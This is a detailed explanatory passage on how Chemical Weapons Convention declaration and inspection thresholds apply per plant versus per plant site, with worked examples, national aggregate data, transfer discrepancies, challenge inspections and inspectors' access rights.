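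A contractor with a single customer is harder to classify. The customer may set the monthly volumes and reimburse the costs, while the contractor employs the staff and runs the equipment. The customer then does most of the production planning and the contractor makes most of the daily decisions, so neither clearly meets all of the Bureau's criteria. If the contractor's building is across town, it is a separate site because it is not locally integrated with the customer's complex. If the building is inside the complex, the Bureau's rule on tenants suggests that it is a separate site, but the British form allows a sub-contractor's plant to be listed within the customer's site.

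Contracts also hide the customer. According to slides that Tang presented, almost every toll process is under a non-disclosure agreement. British officials checked the websites of a sample of contractors for the 2003 paper and found that most offered clients confidentiality. A contractor under such an agreement still has a duty to declare. The British form for Schedule 2 chemicals has a part for customer details, but the form for DOCs covers only the site, its owner and operator, its plants and its output, so a government can't tell from it which company ordered a chemical.

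## Which thresholds are counted per plant and which per plant site

For Schedule 2 chemicals, Schedule 3 chemicals and discrete organic chemicals (DOCs), states always declare the plant site. But the Convention adds up output across the whole site only for DOCs and for the Schedule 3 inspection threshold. For every other threshold, at least one plant must exceed the figure by itself.

| Class | Declaration threshold | Level | Inspection threshold | Level |
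|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, part A, starred (BZ, an incapacitating agent) | 1 kg of the chemical | Plant | 10 kg | Plant |
| Schedule 2, part A, others | 100 kg of one chemical | Plant | 1 tonne | Plant |
| Schedule 2, part B (such as thiodiglycol) | 1 tonne of one chemical | Plant | 10 tonnes | Plant |
| Schedule 3 (such as phosgene) | 30 tonnes of one chemical | Plant | 200 tonnes | Plant site |
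| Unscheduled DOCs | 200 tonnes of all of them together | Plant site | The same 200 tonnes | Plant site |
| PSF chemicals | 30 tonnes of one chemical | Plant | 200 tonnes of one chemical | Plant |

These are yearly quantities, and output has to exceed them. A plant that makes exactly 30 tonnes of phosgene has nothing to declare.

The years counted toward a threshold depend on the class of chemical. A Schedule 2 plant qualifies if it exceeded the threshold in any of the previous three calendar years or expects to in the next one. If the ink maker used 1.2 tonnes of thiodiglycol in one year and none afterwards, the state would still have to declare its site for the following two years. For Schedule 3, only the previous year and the forecast for the next year count, and for DOCs, only the previous year counts.

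The declaration and inspection thresholds for a site's DOC total are the same, so every site declared for that total is also open to routine inspection, but a site declared only because one plant made 50 tonnes of a PSF chemical is not. A site above an inspection threshold may still be unlikely to be inspected. The treaty limits a state's combined inspections under the Schedule 3 and DOC rules to three a year plus 5 per cent of its declared sites of both kinds, up to a maximum of 20, so a state with 100 such sites can receive at most eight.

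Schedule 1 thresholds work differently because the treaty limits how much a state may make. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes does not have to be declared. With the state's approval, a facility can make up to 10 kg a year for those purposes, and one facility can make up to 10 kg a year for protection against chemical weapons. A state may also run one "single small-scale facility", where inspectors check that the total does not exceed a tonne. These totals combine all Schedule 1 chemicals. They apply to a "facility", which can mean a unit, a plant or a plant site, so the level at which amounts are counted is less precise than for the other classes.

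### The wording that sets the level

The treaty text published by the OPCW uses two constructions, both of which appear in the paragraph on DOCs. A state must list plant sites that "produced by synthesis" more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled DOCs. It must also list plant sites that "comprise one or more plants which produced by synthesis" more than 30 tonnes of a PSF chemical. The second wording implies that the 30 tonnes is counted per plant, since there would be no reason to mention plants if it were a total for the site.

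The Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 declaration thresholds both use the phrase "one or more plants", which is not perfectly clear. A threshold for plants that produced more than 30 tonnes could mean that each plant produced more than 30 tonnes or, at a stretch, that the plants did so between them.

Other provisions suggest that the plants' quantities should not be added together. The treaty requires details of "each plant" in the site that "falls under the specifications" of the threshold paragraph, so a single plant must be able to meet them. In 1997 the members also agreed that states must report an increase that changes "the status of a plant" by moving it across a declaration or inspection threshold.

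The OPCW's handbook is more explicit about Schedule 2 inspections. If two or more plants together exceed the inspection threshold but no single plant does, the handbook asks the government to point this out in its cover letter or in a comment. Otherwise, the Secretariat could mistakenly think the site was open to inspection, because the declaration gives the chemical's total for the site.

The handbook is inconsistent elsewhere. A footnote on past activities treats a Schedule 2 chemical as declarable if one or more plants exceeded the threshold, but the matching footnote on forecasts mentions only the plant site. Suppose three plants on one site each expect to use 0.4 tonnes of thiodiglycol. A government following the forecast footnote literally would declare 1.2 tonnes for the coming year, but would have no past activity to declare a year later. This is probably a drafting error, since the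 handbook's main text applies the plant wording to both past and future years.

In the US, the Bureau of Industry and Security's Schedule 2 rule covers companies that exceeded a threshold "at one or more plants on your plant site", which doesn't make clear whether the threshold applies to each plant or to their combined output. The Schedule 3 rule, *Annual declaration requirements for plant sites that produce a Schedule 3 chemical* in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), uses a similar phrase but resolves the ambiguity. A company reporting its production must leave out any plant that made 30 tonnes or less. The threshold must therefore apply to each plant separately, because otherwise a company with three plants making 15 tonnes each would have to declare the site and then report a total of zero.

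Read literally, the 2003 Code of Federal Regulations added plants together for Schedule 2 inspections. It made a declared site subject to routine inspection if the site handled more than ten times the declaration threshold, and it did not mention plants. If the ink maker had two plants that each consumed six tonnes of thiodiglycol, its 12-tonne total would have made the site subject to inspection under that rule, but not under the treaty. The drafters may just have shortened the treaty's wording.

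India's National Authority (NACWC) avoids the problem for DOCs by repeating the treaty almost word for word. Its short DOC guide, *Chemical Weapon Convention Act 2000 Threshold*, applies the 200-tonne threshold to the site and the 30-tonne threshold to "one or more plants". The Bureau of Industry and Security's DOC rule sets the same two thresholds and adds that the 200 tonnes include PSF chemicals.

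PSF chemicals are a kind of DOC, so they count towards the site's DOC total, but the OPCW finds that companies and officials often leave them out. Including them makes the PSF inspection threshold nearly redundant, because a plant that makes more than 200 tonnes of one PSF chemical will almost always take its site above 200 tonnes of DOCs, which is enough for inspection.

One question on the OPCW's form for DOC sites is inconsistent with the treaty, but this does little harm. The treaty's PSF inspection threshold applies to a single plant, while the question is whether the whole site made more than 200 tonnes of one PSF chemical. A company with two plants on a site, each making 150 tonnes of the same PSF chemical, would have to tick "yes", although neither plant reaches the treaty's threshold. The site is open to inspection anyway because it made 300 tonnes of DOCs.

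### Reporting by site after a plant crosses the threshold

A declaration can include amounts from plants that would not have triggered it. The OPCW's handbook gives the example of a site that processed 5.24 tonnes of a Schedule 2 chemical in one plant and 139 kg in a separate pilot plant. The pilot plant alone would not require a declaration, because it is far below the one-tonne threshold. But the main plant is above the threshold, so the site reports both amounts, a total of 5.38 tonnes after rounding.

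PSF chemicals are counted in a similar way within a plant. A plant that makes 20 tonnes each of three PSF chemicals is below the threshold, since no single chemical exceeds 30 tonnes. If it made 35 tonnes of one and 20 tonnes of each of the others, it would count as a PSF plant, and the company would report it under the range that contains the combined 75 tonnes.

For Schedule 3, the American rule excludes the smaller plants. Suppose three plants on one site make 150, 45 and 25 tonnes of phosgene. An American company adds only the 150 and the 45, and declares the range from 30 to 200 tonnes. The OPCW's form calls for the amount produced at the plant site and does not exclude small plants. On that basis the total is 220 tonnes, which falls in the next range.

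Which plants are counted can determine whether inspectors may visit a site. The treaty opens a declared site to routine inspection if its output passed 200 tonnes, a total it describes as an "aggregate of any Schedule 3 chemical above the declaration threshold". The words "above the declaration threshold" may restrict the sum to plants that individually passed 30 tonnes. The American rule follows this reading and adds up only the declared plants, so the phosgene site is not open to routine inspection. But the words may only identify which chemical is meant, in which case all 220 tonnes count.

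The treaty's phrase also leaves some doubt about whether to add different chemicals together. A site might make 150 tonnes of phosgene in one plant and 120 tonnes of hydrogen cyanide, another Schedule 3 chemical, in a second. "Any Schedule 3 chemical" suggests counting each chemical separately, which would put the site below the 200-tonne threshold. "Aggregate" could mean adding them, which gives 270 tonnes. The American rule repeats the phrase "aggregate of any Schedule 3 chemical", so it has the same ambiguity.

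American companies also round their Schedule 3 total to the nearest ten tonnes before choosing a range. A site that made 204 tonnes would round to 200, which falls in the lower range in the OPCW's codes, so the site would appear to be below the inspection threshold when it was slightly above it.

### How to add up DOCs

The DOC total needs its own rules because one chemical is often an ingredient of another, so a company could count the same material several times. The members agreed how to calculate the total in decision C-I/DEC.39 of May 1997.

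A plant that makes several DOCs adds them together, so 50 tonnes of one solvent and 40 tonnes of another count as 90 tonnes. If a plant makes a product in several steps, it counts only the final product, or the last DOC intermediate if the final product is not a DOC. But when one plant makes a DOC intermediate and another plant on the site turns it into another DOC, the site counts both amounts.

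Suppose a building makes 100 tonnes of an intermediate and converts all of it into 120 tonnes of solvent. If the building is one plant, the site's total is 120 tonnes and the state does not have to declare it. If the conversion takes place in a second plant next door, the total is 220 tonnes and the state must declare the site, even though the site ships the same amount of solvent.

A company that divides its site into more plants to avoid one duty may therefore acquire another, because the division has opposite effects on different classes of chemical. Treating the ink maker's two production lines as separate plants would take it below the Schedule 2 inspection threshold, while treating the two steps of the solvent process as separate plants takes that site above the DOC threshold.

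Polymers, the long-chain molecules in most plastics, do not count as DOCs, but the monomers they are made from usually do. A plant site that makes 250 tonnes of a monomer and turns it all into plastic in the same plant has a DOC total of 250 tonnes, because the monomer is the last DOC in the sequence. If it bought the monomer instead, its total would be zero. The 1997 decision also excludes oligomers, which are short chains, and the OPCW's handbook recommends treating molecules with three or more repeating units as oligomers in most cases.

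#### Sites that make only hydrocarbons or explosives

States do not have to list a plant site that exclusively produced hydrocarbons or explosives. The exemption covers hydrocarbons (compounds of only carbon and hydrogen) of any molecular size. It applies to whole plant sites, not to individual plants. Hydrocarbons and explosives that fit the definition of a DOC are still DOCs.

A site that makes 5,000 tonnes of benzene a year and no other DOC is exempt. If the company opens a small plant there that makes five tonnes of acetone, the site no longer makes only hydrocarbons. Its DOC total becomes 5,005 tonnes, and the state must declare the site and include the benzene plants in its plant count. If a neighbouring firm makes the acetone at its own site instead, the benzene site stays exempt and the neighbour's site is far below the threshold.

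### Purification, dilute mixtures and intermediates

Purification counts as production only inside the plant that makes the chemical. The members adopted that rule in 2003 because of an earlier exemption for dilute mixtures. In 2000 they had agreed that states need not declare mixtures containing 30 per cent or less of a Schedule 3 chemical or a Schedule 2, part B chemical. Some reactions yield a weak mixture that a company then concentrates, and the members were concerned that the Convention would apply unevenly if only the concentration straight from the reaction counted.

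Suppose a plant makes 40 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a 20 per cent solution and distils it to 90 per cent. The distillation is part of production, so the plant has made 40 tonnes at a declarable concentration, and the state must declare the site. If a second plant does the distilling, the first has produced only a dilute mixture and the second has only processed it. Schedule 3 declarations cover production alone, so on this reading the state has no site to declare. For a part B chemical in Schedule 2, the state would have to declare the second plant's site, because processing counts and 40 tonnes is far above the one-tonne threshold.

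Countries use different concentration limits. The American rule counts a Schedule 3 chemical in a mixture only if it makes up 80 per cent or more. A plant whose output contains 50 tonnes of the chemical at a concentration of 50 per cent is above the 30-tonne threshold under the OPCW's guideline, but under the American rule none of that output counts. The OPCW asks each government on its forms which limits it applies, so the Secretariat can at least tell why two countries report similar factories differently.

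The limits are stricter for chemicals in part A of Schedule 2. A mixture containing 1 per cent or less of the chemical needs no declaration. If the mixture contains between 1 and 10 per cent, the site is exempt only if the yearly amount is below the inspection threshold, which is 10 kg for BZ and one tonne for the others.

Intermediates count differently for scheduled chemicals than for DOCs. A plant may make phosgene and pipe it straight into the next reaction without storing it. In 2004 the members decided that this still counts as production if the chemical is stable enough to be isolated. Forty tonnes of phosgene made and used up this way would exceed the Schedule 3 threshold, even if the final product were harmless. An ordinary DOC intermediate used the same way would add nothing to the site's DOC total.

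Some processes recover a Schedule 2 chemical and reuse it. Under another 1997 decision, the company counts the amount in the process at the start plus whatever it adds during the year to replace losses. If it counted every pass, a small stock could add up to a very large yearly consumption. For a part B chemical, 0.7 tonnes in the process and 0.5 tonnes of replacement come to 1.2 tonnes, which is above the threshold however many times the chemical is reused. The OPCW's handbook describes recycling on this scale as very rare.

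### Mixed plants and mixed plant sites

A company has to test each class of chemical separately, without adding the classes together. A site with one plant that makes 25 tonnes of phosgene and 190 tonnes of DOCs has nothing to declare, even though the total is 215 tonnes, because the 200-tonne threshold covers only unscheduled DOCs. A site that exceeds the thresholds for two classes is subject to both sets of rules.

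A mixed plant handles more than one class of chemical at declarable levels. A plant is not mixed merely because the first steps towards a Schedule 3 chemical involve a DOC, or because a Schedule 3 process also yields a little of a Schedule 2 chemical. The members also agreed that different parts of a plant count as separate plants if they "could be inspected separately" under the different rules without overlap.

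That last point could conflict with the general advice in the OPCW's handbook, which treats a building with several sets of equipment as one plant with several units. Two production lines at opposite ends of a building might meet the condition if one made a Schedule 3 chemical and the other a Schedule 2 chemical. But this wouldn't help the ink maker divide its building, because both of its lines consume thiodiglycol and fall under the same rules.

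A plant site is mixed if it contains a mixed plant or if its plants fall under different sets of rules. If the ink maker's varnish plant made 35 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical, the state would declare the site twice, once for each Schedule. The OPCW strongly recommends using the same site code in both declarations so that its staff can recognise the site as mixed.

The rules for inspecting these sites, which the members settled in May 1997, keep the classes apart:

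- An inspection follows the rules of the class under which the Secretariat ordered it, including the notice period. A visit under two classes counts as two inspections, even if they take place at the same time.
- Inspectors who walk past a plant of another class on their way to their own have not had access to it. The same is true if they enter a laboratory or warehouse that the two plants share.
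- The yearly limits add up. Since a site can receive two inspections a year for each of Schedule 2, Schedule 3 and DOCs, one that qualifies in all three could receive six.

Six visits in a year would be extraordinary, given how few inspections the OPCW carries out. The separation matters more for access. A team that came to inspect the ink maker's thiodiglycol could enter the varnish plant only to resolve an ambiguity, even though the state had declared both plants.

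### Three plants under one operator, then two

A company runs three neighbouring plants, A, B and C, under one management. All three make the same Schedule 3 chemical, and each also makes DOCs that are not PSF chemicals.

| Plant | Schedule 3 chemical | DOCs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 25 tonnes | 90 tonnes |
| B | 20 tonnes | 70 tonnes |
| C | 15 tonnes | 60 tonnes |
| Site total | 60 tonnes | 220 tonnes |

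The Schedule 3 total of 60 tonnes is twice the declaration threshold, but no plant made more than 30 tonnes, so the state does not declare a Schedule 3 site. The 60 tonnes may still be included in the aggregate national data, which do not identify sites.

The DOC threshold applies to the total over the site, and 220 tonnes exceeds 200. The state therefore declares the site with three plants and a production range of 200 to 1,000 tonnes, and the site is open to routine inspection. Inspectors would be visiting a site that makes 60 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical because of a declaration that covers only its unscheduled chemicals.

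If the company moved all of its Schedule 3 production into plant A, that plant would make 60 tonnes. The state would have to declare the site for Schedule 3 as well, making it a mixed plant site. The site would not be open to a Schedule 3 inspection, because 60 tonnes is below the 200-tonne threshold.

Now suppose plant C passes to another operator, which sets its own budget and production plans, while the reactors and output at all three plants stay the same. There are then two plant sites. Plants A and B together make 160 tonnes of DOCs and plant C makes 60, so neither site reaches 200 tonnes. No plant makes more than 30 tonnes of the Schedule 3 chemical either. The state therefore has no site to declare, and the OPCW can no longer send a routine inspection to any of the three plants.

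The result would be different under the Swiss wording, which groups plants by location, because the three plants would probably remain one works with 220 tonnes of DOCs. It would also be different if plant B's 70 tonnes of DOCs were a single PSF chemical, because plant B alone would exceed the 30-tonne threshold. The state would then have to declare the site containing A and B, though that site would not be open to routine inspection.

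The date of the transfer matters too, because the DOC threshold applies to output over a calendar year. Suppose output is steady and each operator counts only what the plant made under its control. If plant C changes hands at the end of June, the original site's total for that year is 190 tonnes (90 + 70 + 30), which is below the threshold. If the transfer happens at the end of September, the total is 205 tonnes and the state must declare the site for one more year.

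The state then has to take the site off its list. If a state sends no update for a DOC site, the Secretariat assumes production is continuing at the last declared level, and inspectors could arrive at a site that no longer has anything to declare.

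## Production that stays below the threshold at each place

In the last example, a change of operator took three plants off the list of declared sites, although their output stayed the same. A company can also avoid declaration by spreading its production across small sites. Suppose it owns five sites in different towns, each making 150 tonnes of ordinary DOCs a year. The company makes 750 tonnes in all, nearly four times the declaration threshold, but no state has to declare any of the five sites.

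Neither the treaty nor the OPCW's handbook has a rule for adding together quantities from separate sites with the same owner. Quantities are counted by plant, plant site or country, not by company. Swiss firms report imports and exports for the whole company, but that is a national trade rule and does not group factories together. To add up the five sites, member states would have to drop local integration from the definition of a plant site or create a new unit above the plant site.

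### The national total

States report scheduled chemicals at the national level as well as by plant site. In its aggregate national data, each state declares how much of every Schedule 2 chemical the country produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported in the previous year. For Schedule 3 chemicals, it declares only production, imports and exports. It breaks down the trade figures by partner country.

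In 2002 the members agreed guidelines for most of these figures. They set a minimum so that governments would not have to report a few grams made or imported for research. For Schedule 2 they reused the declaration thresholds for plants, which are one tonne for a part B chemical and less for part A. However, as the OPCW explains in its handbook, the thresholds in the national data apply to the country's total for the year, not "at the level of a company, plant site or shipment".

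Suppose two plants in different towns each make 0.8 tonnes of the same part B chemical. Neither plant exceeds one tonne, so the state declares neither site. The national figure should still include all 1.6 tonnes. The result would be the same if the plants stood side by side, because the Schedule 2 threshold for declaring a site applies to each plant separately.

The national minimum applies to each chemical and each activity separately, so some production is too small even for the national figure.

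| Yearly activity | Site declaration | National total |
|---|---|---|
| Two plants each make 0.8 tonnes of the same Schedule 2, part B chemical | None | 1.6 tonnes produced |
| Two plants each make 0.8 tonnes of different part B chemicals | None | None |
| One plant makes 0.8 tonnes of a part B chemical and another consumes all of it | None | None |
| Two plants each make 20 tonnes of the same Schedule 3 chemical | None | 40 tonnes produced, if the state uses a national threshold of 30 tonnes |
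| Five sites each make 150 tonnes of ordinary DOCs | None | No such total exists |

The Schedule 3 result is uncertain because the 2002 guidelines cover imports and exports of those chemicals but not production. The members had agreed no guidelines for Schedule 3 production by January 2022, when the OPCW last revised the handbook, and they do not appear to have agreed any since. The handbook's summary of thresholds nevertheless gives 30 tonnes as the national figure for production. A government that follows the summary would report the 40 tonnes, while one that adds up only the plants it has declared would report nothing. The treaty sets no minimum for national totals, so a third government could reasonably report five tonnes.

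Countries do not declare a national total for DOCs, so the company's 750 tonnes would not appear in its country's declarations. A total might not help much, since it would combine acetone with thousands of other ordinary chemicals.

Even the 1.6 tonnes may go unreported. The guidelines cover how governments report their data and leave them to decide how to collect it. If a country's law makes only plants above the threshold send in figures, its officials will not hear about either plant, and the national total will be 1.6 tonnes too low. Some governments have lacked the power to collect figures even from plants above the threshold. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (Daoudi, Hart and colleagues, 2012), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reported that only 47 per cent of members had laws covering all the key areas. It said the true share was probably lower, because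 members had supplied the information themselves. The share has since risen to about two thirds, judging by the OPCW's 2025 count of members with comprehensive legislation.

### What the totals can reveal

A declared Schedule 2 site reports how much it made of each chemical above the threshold. Anyone with access to these figures and the national total can subtract the declared sites' production from the total. If a country reports making 41.6 tonnes of a chemical and its declared sites account for 40, undeclared plants probably made the other 1.6. The subtraction does not show where those plants are or how many there are. Two plants could have made 0.8 tonnes each, or sixteen could have made 0.1 tonnes each.

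Rounding can also hide the difference. States report scheduled chemicals to three significant figures, so a country that reports 2,340 tonnes may have made up to five tonnes more or less. The output of the two small plants would fall within that margin.

The method hardly works for Schedule 3, because declared sites report only a range. If a country made 500 tonnes of phosgene and had two declared sites, both in the range from 30 to 200 tonnes, undeclared plants could have made anything from 100 to 440 tonnes. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, a US government commentary written before the treaty took effect, attributes the ranges to the large quantities involved and to industry's sensitivity about exact amounts. It describes the purpose of the national data only as enhancing the monitoring of these chemicals.

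### When imports and exports do not match

Trade figures are easier to check because two governments report the same shipment. The Secretariat compares each country's declared exports with its partner's declared imports. If the figures differ, it writes to both governments and encourages them to review their data together.

These mismatches, called transfer discrepancies, are common, and the OPCW describes them as a major, long-standing problem. It considers errors in the national production, processing and consumption figures relatively infrequent. The production figures may be less accurate than this suggests, because only one government reports them, so an omitted plant would produce no mismatch.

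Many discrepancies between export and import reports have innocent causes. If a firm exports 100 tonnes of a mixture that is 40 per cent triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 chemical, the exporting country reports 40 tonnes. The importing country reports nothing if it counts only mixtures of 80 per cent or more, which is the American limit for Schedule 3 production. A cargo that leaves in December and arrives in January appears in the two countries' reports for different years. The handbook also lists weak national laws, traders and customs officers who do not know the rules, and confusion over units of weight.

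Governments also disagreed about what counted as an import or export. In 2008 the members adopted voluntary guidelines that define both as physical movements and exclude goods in transit. The importing country names the country that dispatched the chemical, even if a factory elsewhere made it. Daoudi and colleagues expected the methods for counting mixtures to converge gradually, but ten years later the handbook still listed different concentration limits as a cause of discrepancies.

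Small transfers can fall outside the comparison. If a country exports 20 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical to each of two neighbours, it reports 40 tonnes in total and marks each neighbour as having received less than 30 tonnes. Each neighbour imported only 20 tonnes, so it reports no import unless it bought more elsewhere. All three governments have followed the guidelines, but the Secretariat has no import figures to check against the exports.

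A discrepancy can't show whether someone diverted a cargo or a clerk mistyped a number. Members may also be slow to answer questions about it. They have urged one another to send a first reply within 90 days when the Secretariat queries a declaration, but that deadline does not cover transfer discrepancies.

### Duties with no minimum quantity

The Convention's general ban has no threshold. A toxic chemical or its precursor is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Making 0.8 tonnes for a weapon therefore violates the treaty, just as making 800 tonnes would. According to the American commentary, the drafters wanted the ban to cover even toxic chemicals not yet discovered.

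Quantities below every threshold still matter as evidence. A firm that holds far more of a toxic chemical than its business could use has a weaker claim to a peaceful purpose.

Some narrower duties also apply regardless of the amount. States must declare every plant site that has made a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemical for weapons since 1 January 1946. They may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with the four countries outside the Convention, except in weak mixtures or packaged consumer goods.

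The ban makes a small secret plant illegal but does not help anyone find it. A government willing to lie can also hide large holdings, and Daoudi and colleagues point out that Libya did not fully declare its chemical weapons when it joined the convention. Keeping a plant below the thresholds gives a cheat a separate advantage, because the plant can lawfully go undeclared and an outsider who discovered it would still have to show what it was for.

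#### Clarification requests

A member that doubts another member's compliance can ask for an explanation, either directly from the other government or through the OPCW. The request can concern a factory too small to declare. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)*, an American company has five working days to answer a written request from the Bureau. The Bureau's 2006 bulletin on challenge inspections confirms that this includes requests about undeclared facilities.

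The best-known requests have been about poisonings. After the 2020 attack on Navalny, 45 members put questions to Russia, and Germany and Britain later complained that Russia had not answered, according to Meduza's *Germany, UK, France, and Sweden reply to Russia's questions about Navalny's poisoning* (2021). Those governments had asked Russia directly, according to HSToday, an American security news site.

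The five governments that accused Russia of killing him with epibatidine raised the matter through the OPCW's Executive Council on 5 March 2026. The Council's chairperson circulated Russia's reply eight days later (the OPCW's *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation* (2026)). France raised it again in a letter of 4 May, which the chairperson also circulated (the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026)). These exchanges were about a death, not production, so they offer little guidance on how a government would answer questions about a small factory.

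### Challenge inspections

The strongest measure for an undeclared plant is a challenge inspection. In the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), the Director-General confirmed that no state had ever requested one. No state had requested an investigation of alleged use either, which is a separate procedure for suspected attacks. In February 2026 governments had still not sought a formal investigation of Russia, though the Washington think tank FDD (2026) was urging them to.

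Members have turned to improvised missions instead. Over the past decade the Secretariat has sent teams to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and Britain. Those missions dealt with the use or threatened use of toxic chemicals, so they are a poor guide to how inspectors would search for undeclared production.

The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the procedure in its 2006 bulletin. Once a member requests an inspection, the Executive Council has 12 hours to stop it. This takes a three-quarters majority that finds the request frivolous, abusive or outside the scope of the Convention. The requesting state and the state facing inspection do not vote. Unless the Council blocks the request, the Secretariat gives at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands.

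The requesting state draws a perimeter around the area to be inspected. For a declared facility, this is normally the declared boundary. For an undeclared one, the line must run at least ten metres outside any buildings and may not cut through existing security fences. Nobody has to decide which plants share an operator or what counts as common infrastructure. The host can propose a different line, but it must enclose the whole of the requested area. If the two sides do not agree within 72 hours of the team's arrival at the location, the host's line applies.

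At an undeclared facility, the host has up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them in, and the inspection then lasts up to 84 hours. The host must start recording vehicles leaving the site within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country, and the inspectors take over the recording when they reach the perimeter. They may also take samples of air, soil or effluent just outside it.

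Once inside an undeclared facility, the inspectors negotiate with the host over what they can see. The host can cover equipment, log off computers or limit the team to a certain number of buildings, which the team chooses. It must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it withholds is unrelated to the suspected breach.

This procedure is less useful against production spread over many small places, because a state must know where to send the inspectors, and a national total of 1.6 tonnes does not show where the production is. If the Secretariat gives the minimum notice, 24 hours can also pass before the host has to start watching the exits. An operator could probably clear out a single room faster than a large works, though removing the chemical traces would be harder.

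The OPCW trains inspectors for challenge inspections, but many governments have not made the practical arrangements for them. By the end of May 2025, 51 members had not designated the points of entry that inspectors would use, and 107 had provided no information on radio frequencies. In the United States, a facility's owner has four hours to consent, and if the owner refuses, the government seeks a criminal warrant.

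### The argument over where thresholds should lie

The American commentary argues against lower thresholds. It says the inspection thresholds for Schedule 2 are ten times the declaration thresholds because verifying small amounts is impractical and small amounts pose less risk. It gives similar reasons for leaving the processing and consumption of Schedule 3 chemicals out of routine verification, and adds that these chemicals have very many uses.

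The treaty's limits on inspections strengthen this argument. A state with 100 declared Schedule 3 and DOC sites can receive at most eight inspections a year, or one for every 12 or 13 sites. If lower thresholds raised the number of sites to 400, the limit would be 20 inspections, or one for every 20 sites. Each site would be less likely to be inspected, even if the OPCW could pay for every visit.

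Daoudi and colleagues argued that gaps remain. They were concerned about small facilities that can switch quickly between chemicals, and about microreactors, which are very small reactors that usually run continuously. They thought microreactors could make significant quantities of toxic chemicals, and that inspectors would find this harder to recognise than production in older equipment. Their argument is mainly about recognition, but it also applies to thresholds. These are based on what a plant made or used, or expects to make or use, so a flexible plant can stay below them even if its equipment could make much more.

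The study does not call for lower thresholds and cites no case of a small undeclared plant making weapons. It suggests fewer inspections at some Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 facilities, provided that states keep making strict declarations and the Secretariat monitors the data. The American commentary also favours collecting more information than inspectors can check. Neither estimates how many plants operate below the thresholds, and the OPCW has no count because states do not have to declare them.

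## How inspectors and governments have applied the definition

A state's declaration gives the OPCW the name, address and output of a plant site, but not its boundary. Inspectors usually learn the boundary from the company on the day they arrive. By then, host government officials have often reviewed it with the company. At most sites, the inspectors have only 24 hours for the whole inspection.

### From the notice to the final report

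If the ink maker's complex were in the United States, the OPCW would notify the State Department, which would write to the company. At the same time, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which hosts most inspections of American industry, would ask whether the company consented and wanted help. The current American rules, the Bureau's *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*, give the company four hours to consent, the same as for a challenge inspection. If the company refuses, the Bureau seeks an administrative warrant rather than a criminal one.

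If a company wants help, government officials visit the site before the inspectors arrive. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook*, the company has to explain to these officials how it drew the plant site, so the first people to question the boundary work for the host government. They have a reason to test it, since they may have to defend it later, but the Bureau also aims to minimise disruption to the company.

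Inspectors land at an agreed airport with a mandate from the Director-General that names the site and states the aims of the visit. Officials check the mandate and the team's equipment, and must get the team to the site within 12 hours of landing.

The company presents the boundary in its opening briefing. American rules require the briefing to cover "Delimitation of declared facility", the physical layout, and the plants and units used for the declared work. The ink maker might show a plan of the complex with the ink, varnish and pigment buildings and the warehouse outlined. It would explain that the head of the ink division runs the three plants and that the other divisions are separate businesses. The briefing is the inspectors' best chance to ask why the company drew the boundary there.

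A tour usually follows, though the regulations don't require one. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls it a "windshield" tour and wants it to cover the undeclared plants and common infrastructure as well as the declared plants. The company and the officials plan the inspectors' route beforehand to avoid sensitive areas.

Countries handle the tour differently. The American handbook puts it after the inspection has officially begun, so it uses up some of the inspectors' time. *Verification*, a short guide to inspections from India's National Authority, requires the tour to fit within the three hours allowed for the briefing. British inspections can go ahead without a tour.

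The inspectors then propose a plan, walk through the plants and check the records. They can ask for clarification of anything ambiguous, including the boundary, but they can't redraw it. If an answer doesn't satisfy them, they record the question as unresolved and the OPCW takes it up with the government later.

Within 24 hours of finishing an inspection, the team writes its preliminary findings, which the company and the officials review in draft. The OPCW's template for these findings at DOC sites, which the UK government reproduces, has columns for what the state declared and what the inspectors verified, and rows that include the owner or operator, the address, the production range and the number of plants. It has no row for the boundary, because the state has not declared one, though inspectors may add a diagram if they think it would help delineate the site. The findings will therefore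 show a discrepancy if the state declared the wrong number of plants, but may not show one if the site was drawn too narrowly.

The OPCW issues a final report about two weeks later. It grades discrepancies in three ways, according to the UK government:

- Minor differences, such as a wrong address or number of plants, go under "gather further information". The company usually corrects them in its next declaration.
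- An "issue requiring further attention" is more serious. An example is a plant with declarable activities that the state left out.
- An "uncertainty" means that inspectors lacked the records or access to confirm that nobody was making Schedule 1 chemicals or diverting scheduled ones. A British company responsible for one could face prosecution.

A company that confuses its units with its plants will normally have to do no more than correct a number.

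### What the boundary changes

The treaty gives inspectors a general right of unimpeded access to the inspection site, then narrows that right for each class of chemical. This creates three zones: the declared plant, the rest of the plant site, and everything outside the site boundary.

| Class | Inside the declared plant | Elsewhere on the plant site | Beyond the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | Unimpeded access | To clarify an ambiguity, under the site's facility agreement or, if it has none, under managed access | No routine access |
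| Schedule 3 | Unimpeded access | To clarify an ambiguity, as far as both sides agree | No routine access |
| DOCs | Managed access | To clarify an ambiguity, as far as both sides agree | No routine access |

Under managed access, the host negotiates what the inspectors see, as it does inside an undeclared facility during a challenge inspection. A facility agreement is a standing arrangement between the state and the OPCW for inspecting one site. By the end of 2002, the OPCW's Executive Council had approved only five for Schedule 2 sites, while 59 drafts were waiting with governments.

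Even unimpeded access has limits. *Chemical Industry Inspections*, a training manual from India's National Authority for the officials who escort inspectors, lists feed lines, control equipment and waste areas among the areas open to inspection at a Schedule 2 plant, but only the outside of the reaction vessels. Whatever the class of chemical, companies can also protect confidential information unrelated to the treaty, though the UK government warns that doing so routinely will arouse suspicion.

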